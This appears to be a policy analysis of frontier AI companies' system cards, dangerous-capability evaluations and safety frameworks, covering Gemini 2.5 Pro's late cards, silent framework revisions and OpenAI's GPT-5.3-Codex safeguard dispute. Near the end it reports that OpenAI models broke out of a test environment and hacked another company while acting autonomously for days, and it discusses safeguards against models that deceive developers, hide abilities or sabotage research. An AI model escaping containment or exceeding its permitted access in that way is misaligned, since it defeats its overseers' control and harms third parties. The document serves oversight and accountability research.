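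They found that a single party supplied the scores for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most scores have no corroboration. When several organisations did report on the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Ordinary differences in prompts and settings can cause a gap of that size, so it doesn't necessarily mean that someone misreported.

### What completeness scores do not measure

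All of these studies measure how much a developer discloses, not whether the disclosures are true or whether the reason a company gives for a release change was its real reason. Staufer and colleagues say they scored only the thoroughness of reporting. A report that stated that nobody had reviewed the work, and justified this, would earn full marks for the item on review.

Misleading summaries are probably a bigger problem than outright falsehoods. Chan, an AI safety researcher, argues in the 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct but headline claims are often misleading. One example is OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the task into five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and compared people who had GPT-4 with people who did not. Experts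 with GPT-4 did better at all five stages, and students did better at three. According to Chan, adding up the stages gives a statistically significant improvement for the experts. OpenAI instead treated the stages as five separate hypotheses, applied a correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter, and reported no significant effect.

That study could score well on a checklist, because OpenAI ran the test, reported it and used a standard statistical correction. The dispute is about whether the correction suited the question, and judging that takes a close reading by someone who knows the subject.

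Detailed cards help readers assess a model's capabilities. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with human experts because Google had named its benchmarks and other researchers had published human scores for them. Completeness helps readers much less when they are judging a company's stated reasons for a release decision. A company that held a model back for lack of chips could satisfy every item in STREAM without mentioning the chips.

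### Whether the results support the conclusions

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argues that even the published results often fail to support companies' conclusions. He complains mainly that companies report strong scores on dangerous-capability tests, then conclude that the model is safe enough without explaining how the scores support that conclusion.

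For o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the others. Stein-Perlman thinks these results suggest that o3 had the dangerous capability, or at least don't rule it out, and OpenAI didn't explain why it had decided otherwise.

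OpenAI's case on cyberattacks had a similar gap. OpenAI said its models did not solve enough professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles to be dangerous, but it did not say what percentage would have been enough. Deep Research, an OpenAI system that carries out long research tasks, solved 70% of them.

The Anthropic example matters more for release decisions because safeguards depended on how Anthropic judged each model's capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together, and said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities. It judged that Sonnet 4 was below the level of concern and so did not need the stronger safeguards that its framework calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Anthropic published many scores and gave thresholds for many of the tests, but Stein-Perlman found that it mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests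 the decision depended on. He calls two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

Anthropic had said when testing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that one set of biology tests was no longer hard enough to rule out danger. Its report on Claude 4 used the tests again and said that its models were below the threshold, without mentioning this earlier view. On simulated network attacks, the report said only that Opus 4 had done "generally" better on all three scenarios than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

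Stein-Perlman also argues that companies understate what their models can do because their elicitation is poor. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from an older Claude model, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic had warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says he picked these examples because they were bad, since companies publish too little for a systematic study. If the pattern is common, companies will tend to conclude that a model needs no delay or extra safeguards when better tests would have shown that it did.

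One reader of the post objected that benchmarks leave out much of what makes a person useful in practice, such as working with a lot of material over a long period and learning on the job. On this view, a model that beats experts on written questions might be of little help in a laboratory, so a company could reasonably set its thresholds very high. The same reader thought this made it harder to understand why Anthropic had treated Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. Another reader asked who gets to decide what a good evaluation is.

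The objection about benchmarks may be correct, and OpenAI or Anthropic may have reasoned that way. But it supports Stein-Perlman's main request, that companies write down how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a release decision was based on unpublished evidence, a belief about what benchmarks measure, or a wish to release.

In a comment on his own post, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. He gave little evidence for this beyond calling their safety frameworks weak or vague. Anthropic did apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI added some for GPT-5.3-Codex after its Cyber Range result, so the companies' own accounts contradict the strongest version of his claim. His doubt is still worth keeping in mind with long cards. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic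 spent 30 pages of the Claude 4 card on alignment (whether the model itself might behave harmfully) but also said that its decision did not rest on those tests.

### Reasons for omissions, and later practice

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, is the closest the industry has come to a general defence of leaving information out. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The document sorts information about biological tests by who should see it. The public tier includes the main findings, results on public benchmarks and a study's limitations. Detailed methods, fully specified threats and the "detailed analysis & interpretation of results" belong in a tier for trusted networks, although the Forum says the right tier for some items may depend on what the tests find.

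Stein-Perlman wants the public to have the interpretation, which the Forum would normally keep within the trusted group. The Forum has a point about biology, where a precise account of what a model can't yet do might help someone fill the gap. There seems to be less reason for a company to withhold the score that would have changed its mind. As a compromise for sensitive details, Reed and colleagues suggest that a company show them to an independent third party, which would then state publicly that the testing followed good practice.

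SecureBio published a report on a pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5 independently of the developer, and says it will do so again when that would help transparency. OpenAI has also changed how it handles uncertain results. It concluded that o3 was just short of High in biology, but by the time of GPT-5.3-Codex it was treating its recent models as High in biology, and it extended the label to cybersecurity as a precaution. Since OpenAI now concedes that strong scores may not imply safety, the main question is whether its safeguards are good enough, which its card explained only briefly.

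### Decision details in individual cards

An outsider checking a company's stated reason for a change would want to know who made the decision, what result would have stopped the release, whether the company tested the version it released, and how long the testing took.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex covers the first of these only in part, because the committee it names, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, while the company's leadership decides. The committee's name also doesn't show whether its members agreed, which is why STREAM's reporting criteria include disagreements.

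Companies most consistently leave out what result would have stopped a release. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all failed to state concretely what would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic came closest by giving thresholds for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine the results into a verdict. OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally to signal that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Under its published rule for the High cyber rating, however, the committee can still decide either way on a model that passes all three tests. OpenAI also did not say how many universal jailbreaks would have blocked the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

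Reed and colleagues note that companies may have good reasons not to bind themselves in advance, since the science of testing is young and it can be unclear how to interpret or weigh each result. They suggest that a company publish an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, and revise the set as it learns more. If a company had published such a list in January and delayed a model in March over a result on it, its explanation would be much harder to dismiss as something it thought of afterwards.

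A model's name does not reliably identify which version the company tested. Chan points out that a label such as GPT-4 covers a series of versions with different abilities, which companies often update with little announcement. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with OpenAI's published scores for the original GPT-4, although a newer version that did better on many of the same tests was already available. A single company's card could cause the same confusion if the company tested an early version in January and released a later one in March.

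Testing time is also easy to misread. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours testing the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex, but a large team could put in that many hours within a couple of weeks. The figure does not show how long OpenAI had the results before launch, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether the results could have changed the plan.

Companies' own policies do little to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues found that none of the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI provided for disclosing what access, time and other resources testers had.

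## Late, thin and missing cards

If a company leaves testing dates out of a system card, readers can still use the card's publication date to narrow down when the company ran the tests. If it published the card on launch day, it must have run them before launch. If it published the card three weeks later, it could have run them before or after launch, so readers can't tell whether anyone had the results when the model was released.

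Late and thin cards became a subject of public dispute in 2025, after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a card. Google later published a short card, then a longer one, then a full report. Small differences between these documents are the best public evidence of what Google knew at launch.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card

On 25 March 2025 Google opened an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no card. When Fortune asked why, a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report was "forthcoming". Assurance evaluations are tests by staff outside the team that built the model, and they inform release decisions. On 9 April Nolan and Kahn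 (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the report had still not appeared, and that Google had not answered their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation. According to TIME's later account, she said that Google had already run safety tests but had not published a card because the release was experimental. She said the company wanted to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a card at the production launch. But a few days earlier Google had given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and written on X that it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

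### The first card

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card has a cover and seven numbered pages, the last three of which cover safety. Google compared the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests and reported, for example, that its text answers broke content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. It listed excessive refusals and a preachy tone as the main safety limitations. It gave no results on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, but promised a separate report on those soon.

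Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that two policy experts, Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside, found the card sparse and said it did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A copy dated 16 April does mention the framework, in one line of a list of tests, but gives no results. Either the critics overlooked the line or Google added it later without changing the date.

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". By then it was calling the model a "preview", and it said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, when the final version became fully available.

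Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Alternatively, it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until full release. He also worried that "once per model family" would leave specialised versions without their own cards. That worry proved largely unfounded, as Google DeepMind now lists separate cards for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

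Google changed the label from "experimental" to "preview" without changing the model. It later explained in a footnote that the Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in its April card was the experimental version of 25 March. The policy Doshi described therefore depended on the label, and the public could use the same model under either one.

### What the longer card added

Google replaced the short card with a 17-page version on 28 April, 34 days after the release, and updated it again on 9 May. The added pages are mostly about dangerous capabilities. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had not reached any "critical capability level", the point at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. But the version the public had been using since 25 March had set off an early warning for cyberattacks. Google sets these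 alert thresholds well below the critical levels, and it said it would now test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

Google did not say when it ran these tests, and its two cards suggest different answers. In April it wrote that it had held evaluations "prior to release" and included the framework tests in the list that followed. In May it wrote only that it had conducted evaluations, and it moved the framework tests out of the list into a separate sentence. In its notes on the May version, Google explained changes as small as the order of the rows in a table, but not this rewording.

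In the May card, Google also wrote that "our evaluations of Gemini 2.0 gave us confidence" that the new model was unlikely to reach critical levels. Its framework allows this reasoning. If a model stays below the alert thresholds, Google assumes that the models it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels, and it can release them on that basis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did stay below the critical levels, though the cyber alert shows how much the model had improved.

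Google appears to have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro partly based on its predecessor's results and to have completed the dangerous-capability tests of the new model afterwards. This is consistent with the spokesperson's statement of 2 April, which mentioned development and assurance evaluations but not the framework tests. But the only evidence is the wording. Google may have redrafted the April sentence because the May card covered two versions of the model, and a spokesperson may not distinguish one kind of evaluation from another.

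The scores for the same March version also changed. Its improvement in text safety over Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 3.6 points in April to 7.0 in May, while its gain in following instructions safely fell from 12.6 points to 4.3. Google said the May results came from new and better tests and were not comparable with earlier ones. Updating the tests was reasonable, but it means the May figures can't show what Google's managers saw in March.

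Google's reasoning about AI research ability changed more than its scores did. In the May card, a table gives the model's recalculated average on RE-Bench, the machine-learning research test, as 0.73 of a good human solution. In the text, Google still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance and argued that it was safe because it was "far from matching human performance". By June, the model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, and Google argued instead that it had set its alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and self-contained, which makes them unusually easy for AI systems.

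The June argument may be sound, and Google may have set the threshold long before it had the scores. But outsiders can't check the timing, because Google explained the threshold only after publishing scores that made an explanation necessary.

### The full report

Nolan later wrote in Fortune that Google appeared to have provided the longer report in late June, but the first page of Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is dated 17 June. Doshi (2025) announced the model's general availability that day in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*. Nolan's date may come from the model card, which Google last updated on 27 June. Some citations give later dates because Google also posted the report to a public preprint archive in July, as *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and revised it as late as December.

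The report was on time if the release date is the day the model became generally available, but 84 days late if it is the day the public could first use the model. Google and its critics mostly disagree about which of those days counts as the release.

Only about nine of the report's 38 pages before the references cover the framework tests, roughly as many as in the May card. The main addition on safety is an account of outside testing. Google gave independent groups access to a version called Preview 05-06 for "a number of weeks", paid them for their time, told them to develop their own methods and let them switch off the safety filters. The groups covered cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear risks, deceptive behaviour by the model, and harms to democracy. Their findings were broadly reassuring. On biology and chemistry, for example, the model gave accurate and detailed information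 in some scenarios, but its steps were too general to help an attacker.

Google also acknowledged that these groups "did not test the final model candidate". According to *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), a Google post of the same day, the final model was identical to the 5 June preview. The outside groups had therefore tested a version released six weeks after the first public release and a month before the final one. Their findings, though based on a slightly different model, could have influenced the June launch but not the March one.

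### The lawmakers' letter

In an open letter on 29 August 2025, 60 members of the UK Parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, published the letter. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. They wrote that calling a publicly accessible model "experimental" did not release Google from its obligations. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every release, and name the outside testers and give exact testing dates (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

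Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, only after the release of 25 March. The reply was accurate, but without that date it would probably have misled most people into thinking the institute had checked the model before its release, which was the point the lawmakers cared about.

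Google also named some of its other testers for the first time, telling TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Its card had mentioned "third-party external testers" since 28 April without identifying them.

In its timeline, PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes two charges against Google. The first is that Google violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The Seoul text supports little more than that, because it sets no deadline for publishing a report and "as appropriate" leaves the company a lot of room. The second charge, which concerns the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in risk assessment, is stronger because reporters asked Google directly in April and it answered only in August.

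Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. He said the group was also worried about other companies, and the campaigners did not claim that Google was the worst offender.

### Other companies in 2025

The table compares the Gemini case with four others from the same year. Most of the Gemini dates come from Google's documents, the xAI date comes from xAI's card, and the rest come from TIME and Fortune.

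| Model | Public release | First card or report | Lag | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days | Said it had done rigorous safety testing |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (dangerous-capability results 28 April, full report 17 June) | 22 days (34 and 84 days) | The release was "experimental", then a "preview"; full report due at general availability |
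| Meta Llama 4 | April 2025 | April 2025 | A few days at most | None reported; critics objected to how little the card contained |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No card | "Not a frontier model" |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025, though TIME reported none by 29 August | At least 20 days | None reported |

OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report can be partly checked. The company said its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so GPT-4.1 did not advance the frontier. It also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which is compatible with that claim. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI had found certain risks in GPT-4o, though below the level that would block release. Without a report, they note, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI's reasoning would be stronger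 if the tests of o3 also covered anything GPT-4.1 could do, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a particular dangerous task.

OpenAI published a report for o3 and o4-mini when it released them on 16 April, the same day Google published its first Gemini card. That spring, OpenAI published one card late, published another on time and released GPT-4.1 without one. A lack of staff could explain the late card, but it can't easily explain why OpenAI never planned a report for GPT-4.1.

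Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, criticized OpenAI for launching deep research without a card, but added that the company had supplied some information about its safety tests on request. In this case at least, some account of the testing existed even though the card was missing.

Meta published its Llama 4 card promptly, but Kahn and Nolan judged it to be about as short and general as Google's first card, which came late. Critics made similar complaints about both. The release date of xAI's Grok 4 card is uncertain. TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model, but the card is dated 20 August. Either TIME overlooked the card or xAI put it online later than that date.

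### The record in 2026, and counting pages

By 2026, complaints had shifted from missing cards to short ones. A July 2026 post listed recent cards at 319 pages for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 77 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 26 for Google's Gemini 3, and claimed that Gemini 3.5 had no card.

That last claim is wrong as it stands. Google DeepMind's list includes a card for Gemini 3.5 Flash dated 19 May 2026. The list dates each card by its latest change, so Google had published it by then, at least six weeks before the post. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust* (2026), the company was using Gemini 3.5 models in many of the products it announced at that year's developer conference, so any delay in publishing the card was probably short. The post may have meant Gemini 3.5 Pro, which has no card on the list. United Daily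 News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved that model, and the companies' 2023 promise to report on their models covers only public releases.

The list is less useful for measuring lags, because a later update replaces the original date. 9to5Google reported the announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and the list dates its card to 13 October. Google may have published the card at launch and then revised it, or published it two weeks late. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex came out with the model, so its timing is not in doubt.

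Google's list has cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which, according to a footnote, Google released "as an experimental model only". Under the policy Doshi described, a model that stays experimental never reaches the stage at which a card is due.

Page counts are a poor measure of what a company has disclosed. Fortune and TIME gave different lengths even for Google's first card, which is only a few pages long. Deciding which documents to count is a bigger problem. Google published a separate safety-framework report for Gemini 3 alongside its card, so a fair comparison with a single long document from Anthropic or OpenAI would have to include both. The Gemini 2.5 report was more than twice as long as the May card, but much of the extra length was about how Google built the model and how well it performed.

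Page count is still informative when a card is very short, because a company can't report detailed dangerous-capability results in seven pages that also cover training data, hardware and benchmark scores. Beyond some length, the content matters more. In a comment about the Gemini 3 documents on AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, a reader asked why Google still did not name its outside testers. Naming them would take one line and would let them confirm or dispute what Google said about their work.

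### What the date of a card proves

A system card published on launch day shows that the company had the card's findings before the release, which is necessary for them to have influenced it but doesn't show that they did.

A late card does not establish that testing was unfinished at release. How strongly it suggests this depends on how often companies that have finished testing also publish late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies release 30% of their models before completing the dangerous-capability tests, and that 95% of those models get a late or thin card because full results are rarely ready at launch. If 30% of the other models also get one, because of slow legal review or too few staff, then a late or thin card raises the chance that testing was unfinished from 30% to about 58%. A prompt and complete card lowers it to about 3%.

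On these numbers critics are right to become suspicious, but a late card alone still leaves about a 42% chance that the company had finished its tests. The suspicion should also depend on the company's habits. OpenAI usually publishes at launch, so a late card from OpenAI is stronger evidence of unfinished tests. If Google always holds its full report until general availability, it will publish late whether or not it has finished testing, and the outsider should stay at 30%. Google may have good reasons for the policy, since early versions change quickly and a report on each would soon be out of date, but outsiders still lose one of the few signs of unfinished tests.

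Whether a company has test results matters less to people using its model before those results are published. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google's approach to a carmaker that releases a vehicle and asks the public to report when the brakes fail. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, which said it had tested the model and later reported no critical risks. But for at least a month, anyone worried about hacking could not learn from Google that its newest model would set off an internal warning.

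Companies could settle most of these questions by publishing the dates of their tests, as the lawmakers asked. Without those dates, readers can only tell that a test took place after the version was built and before the results were reported. For Google's dangerous-capability tests of the March version, that period runs from shortly before the launch to 28 April, so the tests could have come before or after the release.

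## How safety frameworks are rewritten, and what that does to stated reasons

Companies often justify a release by saying that it followed their safety framework, but how much this tells an outsider depends on what the framework required at the time. At the end of 2025, xAI's framework required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, before release. In June 2026, xAI replaced this limit with a general promise to judge whether each risk was acceptable, and it published no explanation. A model that lied 60% of the time would have broken the old rule, but xAI could now release it and still say it had followed its framework.

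A company can also keep the text and change how it applies it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week after first publishing the MASK limit in August 2025, although the model lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. (Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies and is a party to one of the disputes below.)

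If a company can revise or reinterpret any rule that would block a release, it can almost always claim to have followed its rules, so the claim is very weak evidence that the rules influenced its decision.

### Changes that companies do not announce

Zhu measured how often companies change their frameworks without telling readers. The study covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Zhu collected every public version still available and whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two versions, for a total of 19 revisions. Zhu traced 12 of these revisions in detail. Most of the others were Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

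For each revision, Zhu looked for every commitment from the old text in the new one, then identified any that were new. A commitment is any statement of what the company does or will do, whether the verb is "must" or "may". This produced 710 entries. Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each commitment, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

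Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the explanation named the commitment or its general type without saying what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
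- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention the other 10. The omission rate is therefore 57% if partial announcements count as omissions and 24% if they don't. One of the unmentioned changes replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for OpenAI's releases with third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion.

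The table covers the eight revisions that came with an explanation. The other four were xAI's, and xAI explained none of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changed commitments that became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
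| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across all eight, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict measure (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% on the lenient one (26% to 35%).

Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of these weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments, most of which presumably add to what a company has promised. If all of them count as strengthening, the share falls to 48%. So companies mostly loosen the promises they change, but frameworks as a whole may not be getting weaker.

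Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings, and the gap was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient measure, the gap nearly disappears (33% against 30%). Companies apparently mentioned the general subject about as often in both cases, but described the change more vaguely when it was a weakening. Google, for example, removed a numerical benchmark from one of its thresholds and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

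This lopsided pattern is more consistent with a gap between what developers present and what they do than with honest confusion, but Zhu does not conclude that anyone hid the changes on purpose. Changelog writers may just be keener to describe the new parts.

### How far to trust the count

Language models did most of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 entries individually. Zhu then had the same model repeat the work three times, and had fresh copies of it recode 249 disputed entries without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No second person coded the entries independently. Agreement among the models shows that Claude can apply the instructions consistently, but human readers might apply them differently. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements.

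The two other models agreed almost perfectly with Zhu's codes on which changes were material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On whether a company had announced a change, they scored only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff, who invented the scale, sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, which affects only the strict rate.

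But during the study, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that companies fail to identify most material changes therefore looks more reliable than any estimate of how many they omit entirely.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. A company that describes its changes by theme will score badly if each theme contains many separate commitments. When Zhu counted by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49%. There is no comparable study of standards in fields such as banking or aviation, so nobody knows whether these rates are unusually high.

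An Anthropic model coded Anthropic's own policies, so it may have favoured them. There is no obvious sign that it did, since the two Anthropic revisions came out at 56% and 67%, on either side of the average.

### What "High" required of GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 critics accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the model's card that treating it as High in cybersecurity meant "activating the associated safeguards". The framework's wording had not changed. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, was in force, and the dispute was about which safeguards it required for a model labelled High.

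The contested safeguards are meant to prevent misalignment, which here means that a model deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. Critics read the framework as requiring them whenever OpenAI used a High-cyber model on a large scale inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute, lists the same requirement, followed by the word "probably".

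Within days of the release, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. If so, OpenAI would also have broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks or face fines. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied and that the group had misread the framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

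OpenAI had already explained its reading in a note in the card, published on release day. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so on its reading the framework did not require these safeguards.

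OpenAI also disclosed in the card that it had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. The admission did not help OpenAI's case, so the company was probably not trying to hide the gap.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler agreed. The "probably" in the earlier summary gives OpenAI some support, since at least one careful reader was unsure of the meaning before the dispute began. But OpenAI published its clarification in the same document in which it claimed to have activated the safeguards, and the clarified meaning was the one under which it had complied. A company would probably offer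 that reading whether or not it had intended it in 2025. A dated drafting note from that year would be much better evidence of what OpenAI meant.

The claim about autonomy is weaker than the claim about wording. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark. A spokesperson said internal experts had confirmed the result. Elsewhere in the card, though, OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and reported that US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that even the previous, less capable model had led autonomous-task benchmarks. OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently, giving the model the High cyber label because it could not rule out the capability but withholding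 the misalignment safeguards because it had no proof of autonomy.

Zhu's measure would not register any of this, because the text stayed the same and the study excludes system cards.

In February, the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation, and there was still no public ruling when Fortune returned to the matter in July. That month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's narrower condition. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, OpenAI promised a technical report but did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the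 models had reached its highest level, Critical.

In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. It also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. That gives some idea of how much computing power a company can save when its rules don't require such safeguards. OpenAI had promised in February to make its intended meaning explicit in a future version. Zhu's list of frameworks, which runs to the summer of 2026, includes no OpenAI version after the second.

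### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to meet the matching safety standard. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, contains a much narrower promise. Anthropic will delay development or release if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

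The pledge had already changed once, in version 2.0 of October 2024. Anthropic now said that if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and its chief executive and one other officer could approve substitute measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation of that version. Anyone who quoted the 2023 pledge in 2025 was quoting text that Anthropic had replaced. Version 2.2, of May 2025, still contained a narrower promise to pause training in some circumstances, and version 3.0 removed that too.

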